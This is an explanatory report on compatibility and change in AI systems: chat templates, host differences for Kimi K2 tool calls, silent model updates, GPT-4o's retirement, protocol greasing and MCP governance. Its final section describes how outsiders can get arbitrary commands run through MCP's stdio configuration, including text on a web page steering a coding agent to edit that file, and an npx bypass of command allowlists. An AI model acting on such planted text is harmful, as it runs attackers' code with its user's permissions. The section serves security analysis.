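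Shared libraries spare developers some of this work. LiteLLM, which converts other companies' formats into Chat Completions, lets the agent toolkit described in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) reach more than 100 providers. But the conversion loses anything Chat Completions cannot represent, such as Anthropic's controls for reusing processed text or Google's data on the sources behind an answer. Ding built a neutral intermediate format to avoid this loss, though he concedes that LiteLLM is more practical for simple forwarding. He argues that the four formats mostly contain the same information, arranged differently, and his tests support that for the formats themselves. OpenAI has since moved on to its Responses interface, and by late 2025 some of its reasoning models were available only there, so the OpenHands toolkit supports both Responses and Chat Completions.

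### Chat templates

A perfectly translated request can still reach the model in the wrong form. The model processes a single sequence of text fragments, called tokens, rather than a list of messages. A chat template converts the list into that sequence, adding markers to show where each turn begins and whose turn it is. Developers fine-tune a chat model on text in one template, so the model is suited to conversations in the same format.

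Different teams fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B from the same base model, but the two models use different markers. Hugging Face's documentation uses them as an example and warns of "drastically worse performance" with the wrong markers. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering. Raschka points out in *why prompt templates matter* that a stray line break or a repeated start marker changes the tokens even when the text looks almost identical.

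Chat templates came to vary in much the same way as the delivery notes. OpenAI published its template, ChatML, in March 2023 and had announced by August that it would stop documenting changes. According to Asimov's Addendum's *Chat Templates*, ChatML became the usual choice for open-weight models in those five months. The published version handled only text and gave incomplete support for tools and reasoning, so each developer extended it separately. There are now hundreds of templates. OpenAI later published another, Harmony, with its gpt-oss open-weight models.

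Hugging Face encouraged developers to distribute the right template with each model. This helps, but users patch those templates too. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* offers an unofficial replacement for the templates of three Qwen generations, and has reached version 22.3. Another account hosts a copy at version 22.1, so two people who installed "the fixed template" may be giving the same model different text.

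How much a wrong or missing template hurts depends on the task. Asimov's Addendum cites a test in which Llama 2 scored 53.1% with its template and 46.29% without one. However, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that leaving the template out raised the accuracy of all six models tested on 200 maths questions. In *CaLLM* (2026), Gemma 3 averaged 0.31 on one set of tasks with Alpaca, a template from another model family, and 0.21 with its own. On a second set, the two templates scored about the same. The maths prompts included a worked example, which a model can continue as text, so the template's markers may have mattered little. They matter much more in a long conversation with tool calls.

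### One tool call on two hosts

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which also sells access to it through an API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running Moonshot's tool-calling test on vLLM. Moonshot's API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls from 4,000 requests, while the published model on vLLM version 0.11.0 produced 218.

All the causes are present in the following example. A user asks an assistant to search for something, and the conversation already contains two searches that another system made. That system labelled them `search:0` and `search:1`, and the messages containing them have no other text.

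On Moonshot's API, software first renames the old labels to `functions.search:0` and `functions.search:1`, the format Kimi's documentation prescribes. The template turns the conversation into text and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then produces a call labelled `functions.search:2`, and the API passes it to the application. On vLLM, the same request could fail in three places.

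1. The marker for the assistant's turn was missing. Kimi's template code accepted the option that adds it, but only through a catch-all for unnamed options. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the options that the code names. Without the marker the model often continued in plain text and made no call at all. This caused most of the failures.
2. vLLM had converted each empty message into a list containing an empty piece of text. The template could handle only plain text, so it printed the programming notation for the list into the middle of the conversation.
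3. With the old labels still in the history, the model sometimes imitated them and produced `search:2`. vLLM's parser split the label at the dot and looked for the function's name in the second part. `functions.search:2` yields "search", but `search:2` has no second part, so the parser raised an error and threw away an otherwise valid call.

No single component was obviously at fault. vLLM had a security reason for dropping the option, the template worked with Moonshot's own software, and the parser followed the published format. Moonshot's renaming of old labels was an example of liberal receiving. It helped customers, but it also meant that developers with badly labelled histories had no reason to correct them until they changed hosts.

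The repairs took both approaches that Thomson and Schinazi contrast. Moonshot corrected the template at the source, which fixed the first two problems for everyone who downloaded the new version. The engineer also proposed making vLLM's parser more forgiving, so that it would accept good calls despite their wrong labels, but this would let the wrong labels remain in use.

After the template corrections, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls (the account gives both 971 and 1,007), but more than 300 others still failed validation. The model sometimes called tools that appeared in the conversation's history but not in the current request. Moonshot's API has a component called the Enforcer, which prevents the model from generating a call to any tool the request doesn't list, and vLLM had no equivalent. Some of what customers took for the model's skill with tools therefore came from software that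 Moonshot had not released with the weights.

### Measuring the differences between hosts

*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that Moonshot created the test the engineer used, K2 Vendor Verifier, because it found that K2's performance varied from one host to another. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for an adapted version, the test sends a host the same conversations that Moonshot used, then compares whether each reply ended in a tool call, and what the call contained, with Moonshot's results.

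A host's output can differ from that baseline without being wrong, because Moonshot's own model makes mistakes. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it is grading. Checking whether a call fits the tool's schema is more neutral, because the result doesn't depend on who runs the test.

Moonshot later released a broader test alongside its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that differences between Moonshot's official API and other hosts were widespread. Many of the odd scores that users reported came from wrong decoding settings, which control how much randomness goes into picking each token. The company's API now enforces fixed settings when the model is in its reasoning mode and checks that applications send earlier reasoning back correctly, an approach close to virtuous intolerance. The new test checks that a host also enforces these settings before measuring the quality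 of its answers. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is manageable for a host but demanding for a small firm choosing between two hosts.

Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The French government's platform for comparing chat models relies on model hosts, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some of them may do this without saying so.

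Downstream developers may be less able to rely on a test passed on one host when they run the model on another. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined a method that returns a set of possible answers, calibrated to include the right one about 90% of the time. On difficult exam questions, the set included the right answer 90.1% of the time when the model ran with the same settings as during calibration. When the settings changed but the model and its precision stayed the same, this fell to 84.2% on average and 71.9% for the worst combinations.

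### Attempts at a common standard

Open Responses aims to turn OpenAI's newer interface into an open standard that many hosts can implement, with tests for compliance. This is clearly better than guessing from one company's behaviour. But the standard governs what passes between the application and the host, and the K2 failures happened inside the host, after it had accepted a valid request.

Asimov's Addendum also argues for a maintained standard for chat templates. Such a standard would mostly help future models, because an existing model needs further training to adapt to a new template. It also might not have stopped vLLM from dropping the option that K2's template needed. Running the whole path from request to tool call, as Moonshot's verifier does, exposed that problem.

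Two other standards cover communication between agents. Agent2Agent (A2A), which originated at Google, prescribes the structures that agents exchange. An "agent card" with fixed fields describes each agent, and a task passes through defined states such as "input-required". The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) prescribes far less. Ecma International, the body that standardises JavaScript, adopted it in December 2025 as ECMA-430. An NLIP message needs only its content, a format such as "text" and a subformat such as "English". Each side then uses its own model to translate the content into whatever internal form it uses. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed structures are brittle because a small change at one end can break communication.

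NLIP would get rid of many mismatched fields, but it makes misunderstandings harder to detect. If a shop's agent sends a request for delivery "by Friday" and the courier's system stores a single delivery date, a model has to infer whether Thursday is acceptable. A missing date in a fixed format produces an error that somebody can fix, whereas a wrong interpretation in NLIP can pass through as a valid message. Two couriers' models may also interpret the same sentence differently. Xing and colleagues call this risk semantic drift and recommend labels, structured attachments and local validation rules, each of which brings back some of the prior agreement that NLIP was supposed to make unnecessary.

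There is little evidence so far on which approach works better. Xing and colleagues, who helped develop NLIP, report that it passed simple coordination messages 8.4 to 9.6 times faster than A2A's development kit on two computers. Most of the gap came from setting up connections, and it shrank to as little as 1.27 times when the software reused them. The measurements exclude the time models spend interpreting messages, a step where NLIP's design adds work. AG2, an agent framework with more than a million downloads a month, added support for NLIP in April 2026, but nobody has reported how many of its users have turned it on. Xing and colleagues expect NLIP to work alongside A2A and MCP through gateways that translate between them. Someone will have to update each gateway whenever either protocol changes.

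## Relying on behaviour nobody promised, and keeping a standard changeable

The maintainer of one of those gateways can read the new specification to see what the protocol's maintainers meant to change. It won't list everything that breaks, because people also come to depend on behaviour that no documentation guaranteed. This can happen even when people use a product exactly as its designers intended. Suppose a library's catalogue service happens to list books in the order the library bought them, though its documentation doesn't specify an order, and a school's program takes the last book on the list to be the newest. When the library moves to another database, the service still returns the right books but in a different order, so the school's program announces the wrong one as the newest.

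### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, spent several years changing code that many other programs depended on, and found that even the simplest change could make some distant system fail. He concluded that once an interface has enough users, it doesn't matter what its developers promise in the contract, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". Another engineer, Titus Winters, named this Hyrum's law. Observable behaviour includes speed, the wording of error messages and bugs.

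Simple arithmetic explains most of it. Suppose each of n users depends on a certain behaviour with probability p, independently of the others. Any one user doesn't depend on it with probability 1 − p, so the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, and the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of depending on an unpromised behaviour, an interface with 1,000 users has about a 9.5% chance of at least one user who does. With 50,000 users, the chance is about 99.3%, though the expected number of such users is only five. A maintainer who changes the behaviour is then almost certain to break somebody's program, while nearly all other users notice nothing.

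With 50,000 users, the word "all" in the law is an exaggeration, because if the interface had 1,000 such behaviours, about seven would still have no dependents. It is also a simplification to treat users as independent, since developers copy one another's code. If the users all went through 100 shared libraries, with 500 users each, and only the libraries' authors decided whether to rely on a behaviour, the chance that anyone depended on it would fall to about 1%. But if a library did rely on it, a change would break the programs of at least 500 people at once.

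### Why a model is an extreme case

The developer of a conventional API can usually correct one function and leave the others unchanged. A language model, by contrast, has a probability distribution over possible outputs for every possible input. Users can observe any part of this behaviour by entering a prompt, but the documentation guarantees almost none of it. They mostly come to rely on tendencies, such as answers of a convenient length or code without commentary. If a firm's software directly runs the code the model writes, an update that adds a helpful sentence of explanation at the top will break the software.

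An update can also shift all these tendencies at once, because fine-tuning typically adjusts all the weights. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made slightly altered copies of five small open-weight models, some by a single step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation. They could often tell a copy from the original by sending just the letter "x" and checking the next token's probabilities, even though the letter had nothing to do with the conversation. Copies made with a lighter method of fine-tuning were harder to detect.

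A model may word the same answer differently each time, so developers soon learn not to depend on an exact sentence. But this randomness also makes it harder to notice changes in the tendencies they do depend on. If an application fails on 2% of requests and an update raises that to 4%, its developer needs roughly 1,100 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

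### Measured drift

In the best-known early measurement, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported large changes on several tasks, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). They also found that a single version gave different answers when asked the same question again, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Their comparison of dated versions showed that successive releases differ, which is a weaker finding than a change in a model under a fixed name.

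Kirgis and colleagues came closer to that in 2026, when they tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at newer versions, so it broke no promise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* objects that none of these studies establishes the smallest change its method could reliably detect.

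DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` is a longer-running example. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the model behind this name changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. The paper defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users without public disclosure. DeepSeek's releases were documented, so they were not silent, but programs that used the name still received each new model.

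Chauvin and colleagues turned their one-letter test into a monitoring service to look for undisclosed changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent "x" to 189 endpoints, each a single model at a single provider, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, partly because providers process many customers' requests together. So the researchers averaged the readings over 24-hour windows and flagged a change only when two neighbouring windows differed by at least 12 standard deviations, measured against that endpoint's usual variation.

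The researchers flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. A high share was likely, however, because about 150 of the 189 endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models. The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Nobody has confirmed what happened in any of the 37 cases, and some may reflect new hardware with little effect on users. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The test costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint by their estimate, but it works only where an API supplies probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to model providers,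 supplied them.

### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, 27% expressed an attachment to it, and 6.3% did both. One user who treated the model as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so the percentages can't be extended to ChatGPT's users in general.

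OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The company said that only about 0.1% of users were still choosing it, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal’, sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. That would be 800,000 people if ChatGPT still had the around 800 million users it had a few months earlier. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reported that a petition to keep the model attracted more than 20,000 signatures.

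Developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API, but not the version many of the protesters were attached to, because OpenAI had never released it in a fixed form. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI gave developers access to the version then in ChatGPT, as `chatgpt-4o-latest`, and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated version. OpenAI removed `chatgpt-4o-latest` in February 2026 without having done so, and the newest dated version is from November 2024.

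OpenAI may have wanted to remove some of what they missed. Wu notes that the company listed reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. A developer who preserved every behaviour somebody depended on would preserve the harmful ones too. Users also cannot always identify what they have lost. Many called GPT-4o's successors "cold" or "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, disputes that description in its title.

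### Pinned versions, notice and tests

The obvious remedy is to let customers stay on the version they know. A pinned version has a dated name, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and is supposed to stay the same. An alias, such as `gpt-5`, points to whichever version the developer currently recommends. All nine model developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each alias pointed to.

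Pinning postpones a change but does not prevent it. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), a post on a web-design blog, reported that OpenAI would withdraw 17 model names, including fine-tuned models, on 23 October. Another post on the blog, *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), says GPT-4o will leave the API on 14 January 2027. Retirement dates can also vary by seller. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

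Customers also have to trust that a pinned model is fixed. None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety evaluation. A developer can also change the system prompt or filters without changing the weights. Stronger guarantees are technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so a customer who records the hash can later check that the version is identical. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent elsewhere, though only one person did the scoring, using public documents, and a second only audited the evidence.

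Some #Keep4o supporters want a permanent solution. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal of 7 October 2026 that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models for archiving, without the training data or methods. Users could then keep the exact model without OpenAI having to run it, but OpenAI couldn't correct or withdraw it once people had copies.

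Downstream developers can prepare for the change themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that they save a set of requests, run a new model on them and automatically block the update if the results fall below a set standard. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure for this, the probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)].

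Here x is a request, and g_t(x) is the kind of outcome version t produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If 30 of 1,000 saved requests have a different kind of outcome under the new version, D is 3%. Some of the 30 may be improvements, so someone has to read them. D also doesn't count cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one, because both are answers. And since the same version can produce different outcomes for the same request, the developer should first run the old version twice to see how much of the 3% is noise.

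These tests cover only the behaviour that a developer knows the product depends on, and developers often rely on unpromised behaviour by accident. The tests are also of limited use near a retirement date, when a developer who blocks the new version will be left without a model.

### Extension points that stop working

Maintainers of a shared protocol can reserve extension points for future needs, but users may come to rely on those points staying unused. In *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170, Internet Architecture Board), Thomson and Pauly (2021) argue that an extension point keeps working only if it is used often, however well it is designed.

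TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, had a sensible way to introduce new versions. The client stated the highest version it supported, and the server was supposed to reply with the highest version they had in common. But a server that disconnected on seeing an unfamiliar version number still worked until a new version came out. So many servers and intermediate devices had this fault that TLS 1.3's designers replaced the mechanism.

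A more damaging example is IPv4, whose designers set aside a block of addresses in 1981 without specifying what it was for. Engineers later took half of it for multicast. Nobody has managed to use the other half, about 268 million addresses or a sixteenth of the IPv4 total, even during the address shortage, because every device along a route would have to accept them.

Email headers, the labelled lines at the top of a message, have had much less trouble. Mail software needs them for basic delivery, and people add new ones so often that every program has to cope with headers it doesn't recognise. HTTP headers work similarly, and new ones spread easily despite a syntax so poor that engineers have been trying to improve it.

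These examples don't fully establish that frequent use keeps an extension point working, since people may also add more to the extension points that already work. Thomson and Pauly include one counterexample. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, required devices to discard any message with a different version number. Old devices correctly discarded messages from later versions, and the transition probably succeeded because the rule was so simple.

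### Greasing, step by step

If an extension point has no real new uses yet, engineers can simulate some. They call this greasing, because it is meant to keep unused parts from rusting shut. The practice began with TLS.

1. The designers reserve a set of values that will never have any meaning. They scatter them irregularly among the possible values, so that a program can't easily filter them out.
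2. A sender picks one of these values at random and includes it in a real message.
3. A correct receiver ignores it, as it would ignore any value it doesn't know.
4. A faulty receiver rejects the message. Its developer finds out early, while few people use the software and the fault is cheap to fix.
5. Years later the maintainers introduce a real new value, and receivers that have been ignoring unfamiliar values all along ignore this one too until they support it.

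A developer can still defeat the scheme by accident. The draft memo *Considerations For Maintaining Protocols Using Grease and Variability* (Pardue, Pauly and Thaler, 2025) describes a protocol in which the values 1 to 4 have meanings and 13 and 42 are grease. In one situation, only 1 and 2 are valid. A careless developer writes code that accepts 1 and 2 and treats everything else as an error, so the code fails when a 13 arrives. The developer then adds a rule to ignore 13 and 42, which stops the failures, but the code will still reject a 5 if the maintainers ever define one. The code should accept 1 and 2, report an error for 3 and 4, and ignore all other values.

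If senders use grease too rarely, the failures it causes are hard to tell from ordinary network errors, and if they use it too predictably, developers write special rules for it. When a company adds greasing to a service that already works and some connections fail, customers will probably blame the company, even though the fault is in someone else's software. Pardue and colleagues therefore advise protocol designers to start greasing very early, before there are working connections to break.

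Greasing tests only whether receivers ignore what they don't recognize, so a receiver that passes may still mishandle a real extension. It also doesn't suit every mechanism. The old TLS method of choosing a version, for example, had no place for meaningless values. Thomson and Pauly say greasing has revealed faults in TLS but that nobody has proved its value more generally.

Senders can apply the same idea to ordinary behaviour by varying anything the specification leaves open. QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, allows pieces of data to arrive in any order. A sender that occasionally shuffles them discourages receivers from relying on a fixed order, though shuffling adds some delay.

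AI protocols could use greasing where ordinary code reads the messages, such as in the list of features an MCP client supports. Greasing tool descriptions is riskier, because a model reads them and a meaningless entry might affect which tool it picks.

### Invariants and flag days

Maintainers can also declare invariants, which are properties they will keep in all future versions. QUIC's are listed in a separate document, which also gives examples of features that may change. This helps conscientious implementers, but others will still rely on whatever they can observe. QUIC's designers encrypted much of the protocol's traffic so that devices between the two ends can't see it or come to depend on it. Encryption doesn't prevent the programs at the two ends from doing so, and according to Thomson and Pauly, those programs cause most of the problems.

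Model developers could promise to keep fixed the behaviour that ordinary software enforces, such as the format of a tool call. They would find it much harder to promise that a model's tone or judgement will stay the same through retraining.

When faulty software has already spread, maintainers may have to force a change. The Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, has an extension mechanism called EDNS. Some DNS servers couldn't handle queries that used it. Resolvers, which send these queries, began retrying without EDNS. This kept everything working but let the faulty servers go unfixed, a typical case of protocol decay. The engineers behind the main resolvers eventually agreed on a flag day, a date in 2019 when they would all remove this fallback.

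The resolvers all dropped the workaround at once, so the failures appeared to come from the faulty servers rather than the resolvers. The plan was feasible because most servers already supported EDNS and many features needed it. Coordinating the change still took an enormous effort, and most users could no longer reach a small number of servers or the names they served.

### Getting people to adopt a better standard

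Maintainers can also publish a replacement and wait for people to switch, but this may take decades. HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, became a standard in 2000. For years, hardly anyone used it except for payments, where the card industry required it. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller ones didn't support HTTPS at all.

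The technology worked, but a site's owner had to buy a certificate and install it, which was notoriously difficult, while an unencrypted site cost almost nothing. Three things changed this. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, removed most of the expense and effort. Browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites, so owners who did nothing risked losing customers. And the American government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These changes came close together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

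Other replacements have had less help. IPv6, which has far more addresses than IPv4, was introduced in 1998 and now reaches about 50% of internet users. The two versions can't communicate directly, so early adopters had to pay to run both. DNSSEC, introduced in 2005, adds signatures to DNS so that a computer can detect a forged address. Its adoption is still below 10%. Signing brings little benefit until other people's software checks the signatures, and there is little reason to check them until many sites have signed. RPKI, which lets networks verify who is entitled to announce a block of addresses through BGP, only recently reached 50% coverage. These figures measure different things (users, domain names and routes), so they are only roughly comparable.

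MCP's maintainers have already faced a small version of this problem. In November 2025, they recommended a new way for clients to register with servers but kept the old one as a fallback. Bucknall and colleagues suggest copying what worked for HTTPS: free tools that scan and certify MCP servers, SDKs that warn users about uncertified ones, and large customers or governments that insist on certification. They add that many of the security features these measures would promote don't exist yet.

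### Who may change an AI protocol

All of these remedies need someone with the authority to decide. For most internet protocols, that is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body that grew out of the ARPANET community in 1986. For MCP, it is the project's maintainers, within the Agentic AI Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues compared how the two groups are run.

| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation | MCP project |
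|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone, as an individual | Member organisations in four paid tiers | Anyone can contribute |
| Who has the final say | A steering group, after rough consensus among participants | Two boards on which eight companies hold all seats but one | Two lead maintainers |
| How they get the position | Ten randomly chosen contributors appoint them | Each of the eight companies names its own representatives | Founders hold it for life |
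| How participants can remove them | A petition by 20 people, then a three-quarters vote of a randomly chosen committee | No procedure | No procedure |

The IETF is less open in practice than these rules imply. People take part as individuals, but companies pay some of them to do it full-time, which has led to accusations of corporate capture. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of draft documents. Critics also complain of a confrontational culture that keeps non-profit organisations out.

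The Agentic AI Foundation has drawn criticism for its written rules. Its charter allows at most eight top-tier members, and it now has eight: Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter. Only MCP's two lead maintainers can propose changes to how the project is governed, and one of them also chairs the foundation's technical committee. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the leaders could favour their employers' products or neglect security work that their employers don't want, though they don't accuse anyone of abusing this power.

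Concentrated control isn't unusual in open-source software. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for machine learning, also has a lead maintainer with the final say, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, has a steering committee of seven that active contributors elect for two-year terms. These examples suggest MCP could give its contributors more control without adopting the IETF's whole system.

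The best argument for the present arrangement is speed. A few people can keep a fast-growing design coherent, and they may be able to make security changes that a larger group would argue about for years. Dissatisfied developers can copy MCP's code and start a rival, but most of the companies that might back one already belong to the foundation.

Controlling a specification also doesn't mean controlling what people run. The IETF standardised HTTPS, but browser makers, a free certificate service and a government got people to use it. In MCP's case, the same few companies sit on the foundation's boards and make many of the leading AI applications. They could probably organise a flag day more easily than the DNS engineers did, but the developers whose servers stopped working would have no vote on the date.

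## Security assumptions that fail in a new use

Maintainers have the strongest reason to force a change when the old behaviour is insecure. A design can become insecure without changing, because its security usually depends on an assumption about who is present or who controls an input, and a new use can make that assumption false. An unlocked filing cabinet is safe enough in an office that only the firm's staff can enter. If the firm rents half the office to another company, strangers can open the cabinet, though someone inspecting the cabinet would find nothing wrong with it.

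### The Social Security number

The US government began issuing Social Security numbers in 1936 to keep track of each worker's earnings. The numbers had to be unique but not secret, because payroll clerks needed to see them and could do little with them except credit wages to a worker's account. From 1946 to 1972, the card carried a notice that it was not for identification.

Other organisations adopted the number anyway, because almost every adult already had one. That did little harm while a bank used it only to tell two customers named John Smith apart. The assumption failed when businesses began to treat knowing the number as proof that a caller was John Smith. This works only if other people don't know the number, and by then employers, universities and insurers all had it on file.

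Social Security numbers were also easier to guess than a secret should be. Until 2011, the first three digits depended on where the person applied, the next two changed slowly in a known order, and the last four ran in sequence. From the late 1980s, many parents obtained a number soon after a baby's birth, so the place and date of birth were often close to those of the application. In *Predicting Social Security Numbers from Public Data* (2009), Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross worked out the pattern from published death records. For people born from 1989 to 2003, they got the first five digits right on the first attempt in 44% of cases, and all nine digits within 1,000 attempts in 8.5%. Random guessing among a billion nine-digit numbers would succeed within 1,000 attempts about once in a million. The government has assigned new numbers at random since 2011, but the old ones are still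 in use and still stored in other people's files.

### Trusted hosts on the early internet

A computer that sends an internet packet fills in its own address, much as a letter-writer fills in the return address on an envelope, and TCP/IP had no way to verify it. This weakness mattered little among research computers whose administrators knew one another, and some programs used the address to decide whose commands to accept without a password. In 1989 the computer scientist Steve Bellovin described the danger in a paper on TCP/IP's security flaws. Bucknall and colleagues recount that an attacker could impersonate a trusted machine and, because parts of the protocol behaved predictably, run commands on machines that trusted it.

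The designers had reasons for their open approach to security. Home access to the network seemed implausible in the 1970s, and researchers valued the free flow of information. Bucknall and colleagues quote one defence of this approach, which adds that strong barriers would be futile in a community whose members all had the skills to get past them.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. The Morris worm disabled more than 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of all those on the internet. One of its several ways of spreading was to use the access that machines already granted one another, which it did without forging addresses. The general public was not yet online, and Morris was just the kind of user the designers had in mind; the number of users had changed more than their character. Even if each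 user is very unlikely to release a worm, somebody probably will once there are enough users, by the same arithmetic as Hyrum's law.

### Who writes an MCP configuration

MCP's local transport, stdio, also depends on trusting insiders. The host's configuration file contains a command for each local server, which the client passes to the operating system to run with the user's permissions. The official SDKs don't check that the command starts an MCP server. If it starts another program, the client gets no valid reply and reports an error, but by then the program has already run.

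This is safe if only people entitled to run programs on the computer can write the configuration, as when a developer types a command into a file on her own laptop. MCP's maintainers knew what they were permitting. The security company Cantina quotes notes from their meeting of 31 March 2026 that equate stdio with "arbitrary local binary execution". But newer uses let other people influence the command:

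- Some web applications let visitors add an MCP server through a form, so a stranger's text can determine what runs on the application's own computer.
- Registries and links offer one-click installation, so a user can run a stranger's command without ever seeing it if the client doesn't display it.
- Coding agents can edit files, including the configuration file, and text on a web page can influence what an agent writes there.

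OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in April 2026, lists critical or high-severity flaws in ten products. They include the format-conversion library LiteLLM and the AI code editor Windsurf, where an attack needed no click from the user. OX ran commands on six production platforms, and nine of the 11 registries it tried accepted a test entry. OX listed patches for only three of the ten products at the time.

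OX put the total exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures come from a vendor that sells protection against such flaws and announced new product features in the same post. An installation is exploitable only if an outsider can influence its launch command, and download counts don't measure that.

OX had contacted Anthropic on 7 January. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, the company replied that this was an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that the design was "a secure default". LangChain, which makes a toolkit for AI applications, said that application authors were responsible for checking untrusted input. Cursor, another AI code editor, pointed out that its users must accept any edit to the configuration file. Anthropic declined to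 change the protocol, and an update to MCP's security policy later clarified its position. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a summary of that policy, explains that starting a malicious local server already lets it run any code. It adds that the SDK's stdio transport "is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't confine the programs it starts.

### Should the maintainers have changed stdio?

OX's case for a change depends on four claims.

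1. The official SDKs run whatever command they receive, and applications built on them inherit this behaviour.
2. Some of those applications let outsiders influence the command.
3. Many application developers won't guard against this themselves.
4. A change to the SDKs would protect everyone downstream at once, at a reasonable cost.

The case for leaving stdio alone has four claims of its own.

1. The purpose of stdio is to start a program on the user's computer.
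2. Anyone entitled to choose that program could run the same code without MCP, so MCP gives them no new power.
3. Harm arises only when an application hands the choice to somebody else, and only its developer knows where its input comes from.
4. A check in the SDKs would restrict legitimate servers without stopping attackers.

The two sides hardly disagree about how the software behaves. Hirschberg (2026), the co-founder of another security company, wrote a hostile response to OX, *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, but even he accepts that the research is sound and that the affected products had real bugs. Ten products are too few to estimate how often developers make this mistake, but they show that experienced teams make it.

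OX's claim that a change would bring instant protection is much weaker. OX mainly proposed manifest-only execution, in which a client would start only verified servers, each described by a manifest, instead of running an arbitrary command. Bucknall and colleagues note that this would have broken the launch path for every existing stdio server. Each server's author would have had to publish a suitable manifest, and client makers would have had to enforce the rule. Applications that kept an old SDK would have gained nothing. In effect, everyone would have had to switch at once, which gets harder to coordinate as more people publish servers.

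OX's other suggestion, a list of permitted commands, would break less but also give less protection. One of the ten flaws OX listed was a way around such a restriction using npx, a command that downloads and runs a published package. Because developers commonly use npx to start legitimate MCP servers, leaving it off the list would block many of those servers, but including it would allow almost anything to run.

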